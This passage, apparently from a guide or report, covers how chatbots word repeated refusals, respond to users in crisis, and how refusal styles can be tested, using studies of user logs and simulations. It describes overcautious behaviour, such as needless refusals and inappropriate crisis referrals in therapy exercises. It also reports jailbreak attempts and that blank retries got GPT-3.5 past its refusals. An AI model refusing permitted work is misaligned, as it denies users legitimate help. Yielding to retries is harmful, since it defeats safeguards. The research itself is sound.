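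The offer is a close second. It would be better if the user seemed worried about losing the job, because they may want to check the employer's rules before admitting in writing that there is no note. It ranks lower here because the user would have to reply again before getting anything usable.

The normative suggestion proposes nearly the same thing as the message but doesn't help the user do it. It also assumes that the user planned to lie to the manager about the illness, when they may have been ill and lacked only the proof. A user who already feels judged by the refusal is likely to hear the suggestion as a second reprimand.

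Even the best of the three alternatives would help the user less than a convincing forgery. The manager may insist on a doctor's note, and some users will foresee this and ask for the forgery again.

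## When the user asks again or gets angry

A user who expects their manager to insist on a doctor's note may ask the assistant again to forge one, and the assistant then has to refuse a second time. Reichl and Kapogianni observe in *A delicate balance* that few researchers have studied what happens after the first "no", although the person who hears it often tries to change the other person's mind.

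### What people do after a "no"

People may accept a refusal, ask why, come back with a better version of the request (as Davidson's host did after a short silence), or insist on the original one. The refuser then has to hold out, give in or compromise. Reichl and Kapogianni use a list of endings from earlier research on disagreements: one side submits, someone withdraws, the speakers change the subject, or they compromise. Only a compromise settles the dispute, which can otherwise come back later in the conversation.

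Reichl and Kapogianni's own material is 17 exchanges from recorded conversations among friends and relatives in Ireland and young people in Britain. Each contains a refusal and some irony. A contested refusal always involves opposing positions, but the researchers call it an interpersonal conflict only if somebody shows bad feeling towards the other person, for example by insulting them or no longer answering. Ten of the 17 exchanges contained no sign of bad feeling. The individual cases are more useful than this count, which doesn't show how often refusals turn into quarrels, because the researchers picked exchanges for their irony and most concerned small matters.

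In one recording, some friends are ordering lunch. One of them urges another to have the soup, and she answers, "Soup's boring." The friend replies that soup lines the stomach, and someone else later insists that it isn't a boring soup. Because she gave a reason, they can argue about that as well as about her choice. She ignores several suggestions, then says she'll have a toasted ham and cheese sandwich, which the first friend mocks as "exciting". She gets her sandwich but hardly speaks to the others for the rest of the recording.

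Another case is closer to a user's complaint about a preachy assistant. Two friends have been telling a woman how to improve her diet, and she has refused every suggestion and tried to change the subject. When one of them recommends an iron tonic, she says, "Okay mommy". The friends stop giving instructions, without defending their advice, and remark on how pale she looks. She joins in. She was objecting to being treated like a child, and a change of manner was enough to end the tension. If a user answers a refusal with "yes, mum", the assistant has probably been giving advice, and it can drop the advice without changing its decision.

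Bad feeling can also continue after a request is dropped. In a third recording, two men tease two women by telling them to do the dishes. The women refuse, and the men soon drop the demand, but the argument about women's roles starts again when one of the men calls a film "too soppy". A user may likewise drop a request and still be annoyed. An assistant that treats every complaint as a repeated request will refuse something the user is no longer asking for.

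### An emergency call that became an argument

Little depended on the outcome of those conversations. *When words fail* (Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen, 1988) analyses a call to the Dallas emergency services in January 1984 that ended in a death. An NZPA-Reuter report from March 1984, *Nurse argued, and woman died*, quotes from the Fire Department's transcript.

Larry Boff rang for an ambulance because his 60-year-old stepmother was having difficulty breathing. The nurse who screened the calls wanted to speak to the stepmother. When Boff asked why she wasn't sending an ambulance, the nurse cited a rule, saying "we can only come out on life-threatening emergencies". Boff replied that this was one. The nurse passed him to her supervisor, who told him to answer her questions. "All right, what are they before she dies?" said Boff, and demanded to know what the hell they wanted. The supervisor threatened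 to hang up if he swore again, and then also insisted on speaking to the stepmother. Boff tried to explain that she couldn't talk, and finally hung up.

Six minutes later Boff's roommate called and ran into the same problems. The nurse sent an ambulance only when she heard that the two men thought the woman was dead. It arrived twelve minutes after the first call began, and paramedics pronounced her dead. (Accounts differ on some details. Park (2019), in *The simple words that saves lives*, has the dispatcher hanging up, and stresses that the caller wouldn't answer many of the questions directly.)

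Whalen and colleagues argue that the two sides produced this outcome together, through ordinary ways of talking. They hold that the effect of words depends on where they come in the sequence and how the other person treats them. Boff answered the nurse in the words of her own rule, which should have settled the matter. But she had just told him what would get him an ambulance, so she could take his answer as a move in an argument rather than a report on the patient. An assistant has the same difficulty when it says in a refusal that no doctor examined the user, and the user answers that one did. The user's claim may be true, but the assistant has just revealed which fact was missing.

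The nurse may have been sensible to ask to speak to the patient at first. Once Boff had explained that his stepmother couldn't talk, asking again could only use up time. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) describes another emergency call with a tragic outcome, in which details such as who the caller was and where she was calling from kept obscuring the danger. As in Boff's call, both speakers contributed to the problem.

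The supervisor's threat started a dispute about manners before anyone had settled the original dispute. Another supervisor told reporters that swearing is usually a sign of a crisis and that "something is really wrong".

This was a single call, and researchers studied it because it went so badly. The refusal was also a mistake, as a Fire Department official admitted, whereas an assistant is right to refuse to forge a document. A user's anger doesn't make forgery acceptable, but it is a reason to reread the conversation for something the assistant missed, because people also get angry when their legitimate requests are refused.

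### Resending and getting round the rules

Chatbot logs give some idea of how often users try again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examined 275,635 requests for stories. The users had received free access to OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, and had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. The study linked nearly identical prompts, even across separate conversations, to follow how people revised a request.

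On sensitive subjects, 17% of the prompts that followed a refusal were near-identical resends within two hours, compared with 8% after other replies. The researchers compared each user's behaviour after refusals with the same user's behaviour after other replies, so the gap isn't just due to impatient people getting more refusals. People presumably resend a prompt after a successful reply because they want another version of the story.

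Users therefore sent the same request again about twice as often after a refusal, but about five in six of their next prompts were something else. The percentages cover only prompts that users went on to send, so they leave out people who gave up. Some of the refusals were probably stock sentences, which leave users few ways to respond except trying again. The researchers didn't compare different styles of refusal, so we don't know whether giving a reason would have led to fewer resends.

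The logs also contain jailbreak attempts, in which users try to get round the models' rules. Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83% of the sets of related prompts that contained a jailbreak attempt, the opening prompt already included one. They conclude that users mostly plan these attempts from the start rather than make them in reaction to a refusal.

That figure may be somewhat too high, because a user who was refused and then wrote a very different prompt would seem to be starting afresh. A few extremely active users also account for many of the sets. Even so, the result gives developers a reason not to expect too much from better wording, since a softer or clearer refusal can't discourage an attempt that the user made before reading it. Wording is more likely to influence people who asked openly and are now deciding what to do next.

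### When a chatbot doesn't understand

Users also have to decide whether to try again when a chatbot fails to understand them. Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied three months of conversations between 1,685 people and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot. In 1,607 of the 17,136 exchanges, the chatbot misread the user's message or couldn't interpret it, and the researchers recorded what the user did next.

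| What the user did next | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Left the subject for a while | 27% |
| Stopped using the chatbot for more than ten days | 18% |
| Dropped the subject for more than ten days | 13% |
| Left the conversation for a while | 7% |
| Rephrased the message | 9% |
| Added words | 7% |
| Repeated the same words | 6% |
| Reworked the message in other ways | 14% |

Customers tried to get the same thing across in only about a third of their responses, perhaps because they could use the bank's website or visit a branch instead. Exact repetition was uncommon, and most typical of users who wanted to restart a subject or stay on one the chatbot had left. Li, Yeh and colleagues think these users repeated themselves to stress what they meant. Someone who resends a request to an assistant may similarly believe that the assistant misunderstood it.

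Users reacted worst when they added an explanation and the chatbot replied that it didn't understand. More than half of them then stayed away for over ten days, although this result comes from only about 40 cases. Users were also more likely to abandon the chatbot after a second consecutive failure (26%) than after a first (15%). The researchers recommend taking particular care with the second and third error messages.

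These were misunderstandings, not refusals, which limits the comparison. The bank's chatbot asked people to rephrase when it couldn't interpret their messages, so rewording was the correct response. An assistant that has decided against a request shouldn't prompt the user to reword it. This is another reason to avoid a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can help with that", which reads much like an error message. The finding about ignored explanations probably applies better to refusals, since people who explain something expect the next reply to take account of it.

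### Refusals repeated word for word

An assistant can ignore a user's explanation by repeating the same refusal. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, found several chatbots doing this in conversations about theft, dishonesty and other moral problems. The users were all simulated by a language model, which played people with defined personalities in 298 scenarios and talked to five chatbots, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. Each chatbot went through each scenario twice, for a total of 2,980 conversations. In one of the two runs, the simulated user was set to start out hesitant, become angry by the middle, and end weary and unmoved.

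In one example, the simulated user excuses a theft by saying that the store has insurance. The chatbot answers, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior." The user objects that nobody is getting hurt, and the chatbot repeats the same sentence. Deng and colleagues call this an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or gives up while the chatbot doesn't change its response.

The simulation can't show that repetition makes people angry, because the simulated users were scheduled to get angrier whatever the chatbot wrote. The researchers also defined failure very broadly. Even without the schedule, an automated judge found at least one breakdown in 84% of the conversations on harmless subjects. The example does show a fault in the reply, because the user had made a new argument, though a weak one, and the chatbot ignored it.

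Some chatbots made the opposite mistake and changed their position along with their wording. One first said that the user's behaviour was no "huge deal", later demanded that the user take full responsibility, and finally said it would apologise to the manager itself. Another conceded that taking one vase might not matter much. Deng and colleagues advise developers to keep the assistant's position stable, have it notice rising emotion, and follow a refusal with something that lets the conversation continue, such as acknowledging the user's view or proposing a next step.

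### The second and third refusal

The evidence suggests a procedure for repeated refusals, although nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. The assistant should first work out whether the user is giving a fact that changes the answer, asking for a reason, complaining about the assistant's tone, or just repeating the request. If the first refusal was a mistake, the assistant should say so and help. If the answer is still no, the reply could change as follows.

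| | Second refusal | Third refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The same, stated plainly | The same, with a clear sign that asking again won't change it |
| Reason | The same reason, applied to what the user has just said | Left out, unless the user has raised a new point |
| Alternative | Adjusted to what the user has added | Whatever is still useful, in a sentence or a short draft |
| Question | One, if the answer would change the help | Usually none |

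The assistant should give the same main reason each time it refuses, because a new reason makes the earlier ones look like excuses. It should vary the part that responds to the user. Some assertiveness courses teach people to repeat the same "no", which gives the other person nothing new to argue against. That suits a third refusal better than a second, because at the second the user may still think the assistant has misunderstood.

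A question is worth asking only if the user can answer it and the answer could change the assistant's response. The Dallas nurse asked to speak to the patient, but the caller could not meet that request. If an assistant would refuse a request whatever its purpose, asking why the user wants it changes nothing and raises false hopes.

New facts are harder to deal with, because a user who has just read a refusal knows what to claim. The assistant usually can't check whether the claim is true, so it should be slower to believe the user when a false claim would lead to more harm. It can accept without proof that someone was ill when it helps with a message to a manager, but it needs far more than a sudden change of story before giving out something dangerous.

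The assistant should stop explaining its refusal when the user stops raising new points, because someone who repeats the same demand has already read the explanation. This will often be at the third refusal, but the content of the message matters more than the count. A user who asks a sincere question after five refusals should still get an answer.

Swearing needs no comment. A remark about the user's language would start a second argument, as it did in Dallas, and an assistant has no feelings that the user is obliged to spare, as far as anyone knows. It should answer whatever the message contains about the user's problem and leave the insult alone. (If the anger suggests that somebody may be in danger, the reply has to deal with that first.)

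In most cases the assistant can end the argument and keep the conversation going by giving a short answer about the refused request and staying available for anything else. Some assistants can also end the conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes the rules for this ability in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model could use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning, and never where there was a possible risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. The ability seems to have been meant to protect the model's own possible welfare, not to enforce refusals.

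Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a much lower threshold for ending a conversation. Ensign and colleagues quote an instruction to stop responding whenever there was "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user", and report complaints that the chatbot ended conversations too often. Closing a conversation also does little to stop a determined user, who can open another. Of the story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues traced back to an earlier version, 94% were in a different conversation from that version. Developers should therefore end conversations only for sustained abuse. A user who is merely persistent may still need help that the assistant can provide.

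### Pressing for the forged note

Suppose the assistant has declined to write the doctor's note and drafted a message to the manager instead. The user replies that they really were ill, that everybody does this, and that the assistant should just write the note.

A second refusal could read, "You may well have been ill, but the note would still lead your employer to think a doctor had confirmed it, so I won't write it. When do you have to give them something?" This repeats the assistant's earlier reason and applies it to the user's point about being ill. The reply doesn't address the claim that everybody does this, because the claim doesn't affect the reason and answering it would lead to an argument about how common forged notes are. The question helps the assistant decide what to suggest. With several days left, the user might be able to visit a clinic first, but with only a few hours,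 asking for more time is more realistic.

The user replies that the note is due tomorrow, that they'll be fired without it, and that the assistant is useless. The deadline and the risk of being fired make the problem more serious and change what would help, but the note would still deceive the employer. The assistant could write, "That doesn't leave you long. I won't write the note, and asking again won't change that, but you could send this tonight: 'I don't have a doctor's note for [day]. Could I have until [day] to ask a clinic what it can confirm?'" This reply doesn't repeat the reason for the refusal, which the user hasn't disputed, or mention the insult.

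If the user then pastes in the original request, one or two sentences are enough: "My answer on the note is the same. I can still help with the message to your manager." The assistant can give almost the same reply to any further repeats, because the user has added nothing new to respond to.

The user might instead say that the note is now for a play. The assistant should judge that request together with the rest of the conversation, and could answer, "You've told me you need this for work tomorrow, so I'd be writing the same note." Careful wording of the earlier refusals can't help if the user starts a new conversation, because an assistant with no memory of the old one would see only a request for a stage prop.

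If the user gives up on the note and asks whether they are entitled to sick pay, the assistant should answer as it would answer anyone else, without bringing up the forgery.

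## Declining when the user is in distress

People who tell an assistant about grief, abuse or thoughts of suicide often want the conversation itself, so a refusal can take away what they came for. Assistants generally suggest a doctor, a therapist or a crisis line instead, but this is less useful to people who turn to an assistant because they can't get that kind of help or don't trust it.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, that was about a million people a week.

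### Before, during and after the refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people in the United States how such refusals feel. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who had used an assistant for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted a reply as a refusal if the assistant declined openly or steered the conversation elsewhere.

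Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five stages, which begin before the assistant has declined anything.

| Stage | What a user described | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations form | Coming to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly from newspaper articles | An early explanation of what the assistant can and can't do |
| Something triggers the refusal | Mentioning that one drink now made him tired, and being told to see a doctor | A clarifying question before any refusal |
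| The assistant words the refusal | Feeling shame on reading "I can't talk about that" | Wording that doesn't blame the user, and a way to keep talking |
| The assistant refers the user elsewhere | Feeling "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor | Help the person can actually reach, with some choice |
| The user deals with the aftermath | Moving to another chatbot | Follow-up, and support that continues |

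Some users believe they have a friendship with an assistant, even though the assistant has no friendship to lose. One user was angry when ChatGPT declined to discuss a subject: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything." A therapist warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude from a refusal that even the AI didn't want to help.

The man who mentioned his drink was talking about getting older, not asking for medical advice, so the refusal was a mistake that kinder wording could not have fixed. He also described the study's clearest case of perceived paternalism, saying that he had a telephone and knew that doctors existed.

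One woman found a chatbot's open refusals shaming but came to prefer them to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell what had happened. She called the changes of subject "camouflaged" and said they made her doubt the rest of what the chatbot wrote. It is therefore safer for a chatbot to refuse openly in a gentle tone than to hide the refusal.

Several users wanted the assistant to blame its own limits. One liked how the companion app Replika says, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." If a rule stopped the app, that excuse is false, and it suggests that the user should try again later. But an assistant can't see the user or check that they are safe, and it can honestly say so when that is why it is declining.

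### Ratings of short-term and long-term effects

The survey participants also read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. The average rating was 3.49 for the first minutes or hours and 4.07 for the following days, weeks or months. On average, participants expected refusals to be slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral later.

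One user's experience fits that pattern. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided the advice was right. He also called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

The ratings are weak evidence of what happens over time, because participants judged written scenarios and nobody followed the people in them. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever received a refusal while seeking support. Tang and colleagues built the scenarios from news reports and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences. They also did not test whether the difference between the two averages could be due to chance. The interviews are more useful because they show several ways refusals hurt people, though not how often this happens.

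### Referrals that users distrust

One interviewed user would not call 988, the American crisis line. She said a call could bring the police to her door, and the line had once checked her location. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines can trace callers and send officers when they believe someone is in immediate danger. The same woman has a disability and found suggestions such as taking a walk outside useless and upsetting.

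The professionals understood the problem but mostly still favoured referral. One said that being given only a crisis number can make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". Another saw no better default, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret what a chatbot writes.

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Developers can still decide what the assistant says before and after the referral, and whether the conversation continues afterward.

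A referral can also be inappropriate. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examined how models behaved in therapy exercises, including one in which a patient deliberately relives a traumatic memory under controlled conditions. It reports 274 cases in which models inserted crisis lines or emergency services when doing so was clinically inappropriate. Google's Gemini accounted for 139 and Anthropic's Sonnet for two. These were structured exercises, so the result does not justify withholding a crisis number from someone who may be in danger. But the gap between the models suggests that a model can learn to distinguish a painful subject from an emergency.

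### Sympathy with disapproval

Li and colleagues compared refusals across types of harm and found the most sympathy and apologies in those about suicide and self-harm. These refusals also contained the least condemnation, but about 40% condemned the request. Li and colleagues point out that people who harm themselves often already feel ashamed, and that British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

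The 40% includes some fairly mild remarks. In the worked examples given to the automated judge, a refusal that called self-harm "not a healthy coping mechanism" counted as condemnation, while one that said only that the model could not provide instructions for self-harm did not. The figure is also based on only 15 prompts.

Even a mild judgement, such as saying that self-harm is unhealthy, does little good when a user is in distress, and it doesn't make the refusal any clearer. The assistant has to withhold the dangerous information, and it can give the person's safety as the reason: "I won't go into that, because it could put you in more danger."

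The coding counted "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling" as an apology, although it expresses sympathy and admits no fault. An assistant that leaves out "sorry" when it rightly declines to forge a document has no reason to leave out this kind of sympathy. But sympathy doesn't make up for a reply that then shuts the user out. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that it was really sorry the user felt this way and then added its stock sentence about being unable to assist.

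### When the user declines the referral

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite situation, in which the chatbot makes a recommendation and the user says no. The study used 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026.

Each conversation began with a message expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply recommended help again, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

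In its first reply, the chatbot recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, almost always naming a specific service, and asked about the user's safety in 73%.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 of the ten refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

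The score doesn't show whether a chatbot was attentive to the danger. The four Claude models, which scored low, rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored high, but once the subject had changed, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was almost as persistent with referrals, asked in 91%.

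Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked why the user was refusing it. Nepal and colleagues contrast this with gatekeeper training, which teaches members of the public to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to get help, and connect them with someone who can provide it. Persuading someone depends largely on understanding what is stopping them. Repeating the crisis number doesn't help someone who fears a visit from the police or someone who can't pay for a therapist, and the two need different suggestions.

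The chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (correlation −0.80). After a user refused a referral, for example, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The correlation was nearly as strong when the researchers looked only at replies to the user's first refusal. It doesn't show that warm language makes a chatbot stop making referrals, since developers may have trained both behaviors together.

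The scripted user gave the same ten answers whatever the chatbot wrote and could never accept help, so the study can't show which approach works. The chatbots also ran without the instructions and safeguards that consumer products may add. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they don't treat ten repetitions as ideal.

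### Pauses before agreement

People in real crisis conversations sometimes change their minds. A delayed answer usually makes listeners expect a refusal, but *When delayed responses are productive* (2020) describes cases where the delay came before cooperation. The conversations were between police negotiators and suicidal people, emergency services and suicidal callers, mediators and potential clients, and salespeople and customers.

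In these cases, one person had already resisted what the other was trying to do, and a later delay could signal that a more cooperative answer was coming. The explanation is that someone who agrees immediately after saying no appears to have given in, whereas a delay separates the new answer from the proposal they turned down and lets them save some face. The study shows that a delay can work this way, not that it usually does.

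A chatbot can't tell whether a user who stops typing is thinking or has left. An assistant should make it easy for the user to accept help later. If it presses for an answer about the crisis line in every reply, the user has to keep saying no, and each "no" may make it more awkward to say yes. The assistant could mention the help once, talk about what the user wants to talk about, and bring up the help again later.

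Many chatbots already do something similar. In Nepal and colleagues' study, 54% of conversations contained a new referral after the user had changed the subject. The odds of a new referral were about ten times higher when the user had expressed an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead. That difference makes sense because leaving someone time to reconsider is riskier when they may act soon. It is unknown whether a real user would be more willing to accept the second offer.

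### The compassionate completion proposal

Ni and Yang call the distress caused by a sudden safety cutoff "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They compare the cutoff to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which violates professional ethics. They argue that a therapist who has to restrict a patient's choices in a crisis stays involved, whereas a chatbot that posts a safety notice and stops gives the user no further support.

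Under their proposed remedy, a "compassionate completion standard", the assistant explains its limits before any crisis arises. When a sensitive subject comes up, it acknowledges the user's feelings, explains in plain language which rule applies, and offers two to four safe options. It then takes responsibility for the limit, with a line such as "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Finally, it helps plan the next step, checks that the plan suits the user, and says how the conversation can resume.

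This is a proposal without outcome data. Ni and Yang present it as a design hypothesis, and their direct evidence of the harm is mostly users' own accounts, including an anonymous social media post. They also acknowledge that a chatbot has no professional accountability and no shared treatment goals with the user, which weakens the comparison with therapy. (Ni founded a company that works on AI in education and mental health. The paper states that it promotes no product.)

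Much of the proposal matches what Tang and colleagues' participants asked for, but its warmth could weaken a boundary the assistant needs to keep. Ni and Yang themselves want trials to check whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations. If a developer spread the steps over several replies, a person in danger might also wait longer for a crisis number than they do now.

Warmth can also encourage people to rely on the assistant instead of on other people. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which used simulated conversations to look for failures in mental health chatbots, advises designers to avoid language that makes the chatbot the user's main support. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study thought it dangerous for people to expect an assistant to be their partner, doctor and adviser at once. Another suggested that a chatbot could get people to call for help by using their reluctance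 to disappoint it. That might work, but it would depend on the same attachment that worried the first professional.

Some reassurance also overstates what the assistant knows. In the therapy exercises, three of the four models told the patient "you are safe" in more than a third of their replies. This undermines exposure therapy, in which patients are supposed to learn that they can bear distress without being soothed. In an ordinary chat, the assistant usually cannot know whether the user is safe.

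An assistant can avoid most of these problems by being warm about what the person has said and modest about its own role. For example, it can accurately say "You can keep talking to me about this" if it will continue the conversation, but saying "I'm not going anywhere" would overstate its role by promising companionship.

### A sequence for the reply

The research supports a rough order for the parts of the reply, although no one has tested it as a whole. The order is a guide to wording and doesn't replace clinical advice.

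1. *Acknowledge what the person said,* in a sentence, without guessing at a diagnosis.
2. *Ask about immediate safety* if the message suggests danger. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a set of criteria that clinicians helped to develop for chatbots used by adolescents, includes this. *TherapyProbe* likewise puts the assessment of risk before any reassurance.
3. *Suggest outside help that the person could use,* with a choice where possible. The *SAFE-Teen* criteria include helping a young person to identify supporters such as trusted adults, as well as professional or crisis services where appropriate.
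4. *State exactly what the assistant won't do,* and say that the user can go on talking. Declining to describe a method of self-harm doesn't require declining to discuss how the person feels.
5. *If the person turns the help down, ask what makes it difficult,* and change the suggestion to fit the answer.
6. *Return to the subject later,* and sooner if the person has spoken of acting.

A refusal usually belongs at the start of the reply. When the user is in distress, it comes later, because their safety matters more than how quickly they learn what the assistant won't do. If the user has asked directly for something dangerous, the refusal should come right after the sentence acknowledging their distress, so that nothing in the reply looks like the start of an answer.

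Suppose the user who wants a doctor's note now explains that they missed the shift because they have been thinking about killing themselves, and says that they still need the note. The assistant could reply:

"I'm sorry you've been having those thoughts. Are you thinking of acting on them today? If you might, please contact emergency services or a crisis line now. In the United States, you can call 988. I still won't write the note, but I can help with your manager, and you can keep talking to me about the rest."

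The refusal takes half a sentence and gives no reason, because the user already knows the reason and debating forgery would be a distraction. If the user had said they were about to act, the assistant could reply without mentioning the note.

The user answers that they won't call anyone because the police came last time. They haven't said whether they are in danger, so the assistant should ask again and also respond to their reason for not calling: "After that, I can see why you don't want to call. Do you think you might act on these thoughts today? Is there someone you trust who could be with you, or would seeing a doctor feel different from calling a crisis line?"

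If the user says they could face seeing a doctor, the referral may also help with the original problem. The doctor can decide what to put in a genuine note, and the assistant can offer to draft a message asking the manager to wait for it.

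## Testing whether a refusal style works

Developers who adopt a new refusal style will usually have to test it themselves, because most published experiments used older models, imaginary requests or participants who couldn't reply to the assistant. Before running a test, a developer has to decide what would count as success.

### What to measure

After a good refusal, the user knows what the assistant won't do, has little reason to argue, and doesn't get the dangerous material a few messages later. No single measure covers all three outcomes, and a poor refusal can score well on any one measure.

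| Measure | How to collect it | How a poor refusal could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask users what the assistant won't do, and whether more detail would change its answer | A curt "no" is easy to understand, however unhelpful |
| Acceptance | Ask whether the refusal was fair, and whether the assistant overrode their judgement | The assistant gives a false excuse that users can't check |
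| Resending | Count users who ask for the same thing again, including in new conversations | Users take the request to another assistant |
| Anger | Look for insults and complaints in the next message | The angriest users leave without writing anything |
| Departure | Count users who send nothing more, and those who don't come back within a month | A vague refusal keeps people trying |
| Harm prevented | Check whether users eventually get the withheld material | The assistant refuses everything, including harmless requests |

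The most important outcome is how much harm a refusal prevents, but this is also the hardest to measure because a developer's logs record only what its own assistant provided. A user who is refused a forged doctor's note may get one from another chatbot, and at least one person Tang and colleagues interviewed switched chatbots after a refusal. The nearest practical measure is how often the assistant later provides what it refused, in the same conversation or a new one.

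Users may accept a refusal only after some time, as some of Tang and colleagues' participants did, so a developer should question some users immediately and others a few days later.

To measure anger and argument, a test can sort users' next messages with the categories in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026). Biswas and Lin had a language model classify 489,283 replies to chatbots. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is checking, one who disputes or corrects the answer is challenging, and one who carries on is accepting. When the chatbot's message contained a refusal, checking was 1.83 times as likely relative to accepting, and challenging 2.09 times as likely, after adjustment for topic, length and model.

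Biswas and Lin's sample leaves out users who never replied. It includes only chatbot messages that made a claim or recommendation the user could check, so it would exclude most bare refusals. They also count users who carried on but were still annoyed as "accepting." They warn against treating fewer follow-up questions as proof that a chatbot has resolved a user's concern.

### Kireyev's natural experiment

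The best evidence on how refusals affect what users do comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Answering some risky requests at random and refusing the rest would mean deliberately giving people help that the developer considers harmful. Kireyev realised that chatbots already do something similar by accident, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and so may refuse a request in one conversation and grant the identical request in another. In the logs of one GPT-4 version, ten conversations open with the same request for an invented episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, and the model refused nine times and complied once.

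Larsen (2025) shows in *The Instability of Safety* that such reversals are common, at least in small models. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each with different random settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not always get the same decision. In the one model Larsen examined more closely, decisions varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. A natural experiment of this kind therefore reveals most about borderline requests and little about requests that a model always refuses, because there are no answered conversations to compare those with.

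Kireyev used 354,127 English conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The analysis covered those whose opening message had received at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. An AI judge decided whether the chatbot's first reply was a refusal. The outcome was re-engagement, meaning whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev wanted to estimate this quantity:

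E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

*T* = 1 means that the model refused. *Y*(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and *Y*(0) is defined the same way for an answer. *E* is the average, and the part after the bar limits it to conversations in which the model refused. The whole expression measures how much more or less often refused users sent another message than they would have if the model had answered them.

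Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done if the chatbot had answered, so Kireyev estimated it from answered conversations with similar wording and similar risk scores. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, the statistical model estimated a 29% chance that the user would have sent another message after an answer. The user sent nothing after the refusal, so the conversation counted as a loss of 0.29. The method averages these differences, then corrects for errors in its predictions about answered users, giving most weight to users whose prompts the chatbot was likely to refuse.

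A raw comparison of refused and answered users can greatly overstate how many people leave because of a refusal. Refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and people who send those often leave after one reply whatever it contains. Users whom the open model Koala-13b refused were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message than users it answered, but after adjustment the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

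The adjustment works only if the prompt's text and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. They might miss, for example, a subtle sign of a jailbreak attempt that makes the model refuse and also indicates a user who is likely to persist. A hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to explain away six of the 13 most precise estimates, but a weaker one could explain away the others.

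### What the refusals cost

Kireyev obtained 19 estimates for 15 models, because four of the models appeared in two sets of conversations. Thirteen estimates were precise enough to interpret, and seven of those showed a significant drop in re-engagement.

| Model | Conversations | Loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, riskier | 17.4 | 6.5 to 28.3 |
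| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, riskier | 13.4 | 7.1 to 19.7 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 11.9 | 7.7 to 16.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, riskier | 9.8 | 4.9 to 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 7.6 | 2.7 to 12.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 7.1 | 1.4 to 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, riskier | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.4 |

When Kireyev used a different AI judge to identify refusals, six of the seven losses remained significant. Vicuna-13b's loss fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

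The other six precise estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of them, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, had the opposite sign, with users 8.2 points more likely to send another message after a refusal. However, 41% of the messages that followed these refusals were empty. Users sent these blank messages to make the model try again, and they stayed because the refusal was easy to get past. A spot check found that the model often produced the refused material when it retried.

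GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in riskier traffic, although the model version was the same. Kireyev concludes that the size of the loss depends partly on who the users are, so developers should measure it on their own logs. The advice is sensible, but the two intervals overlap, so some of the difference could be chance.

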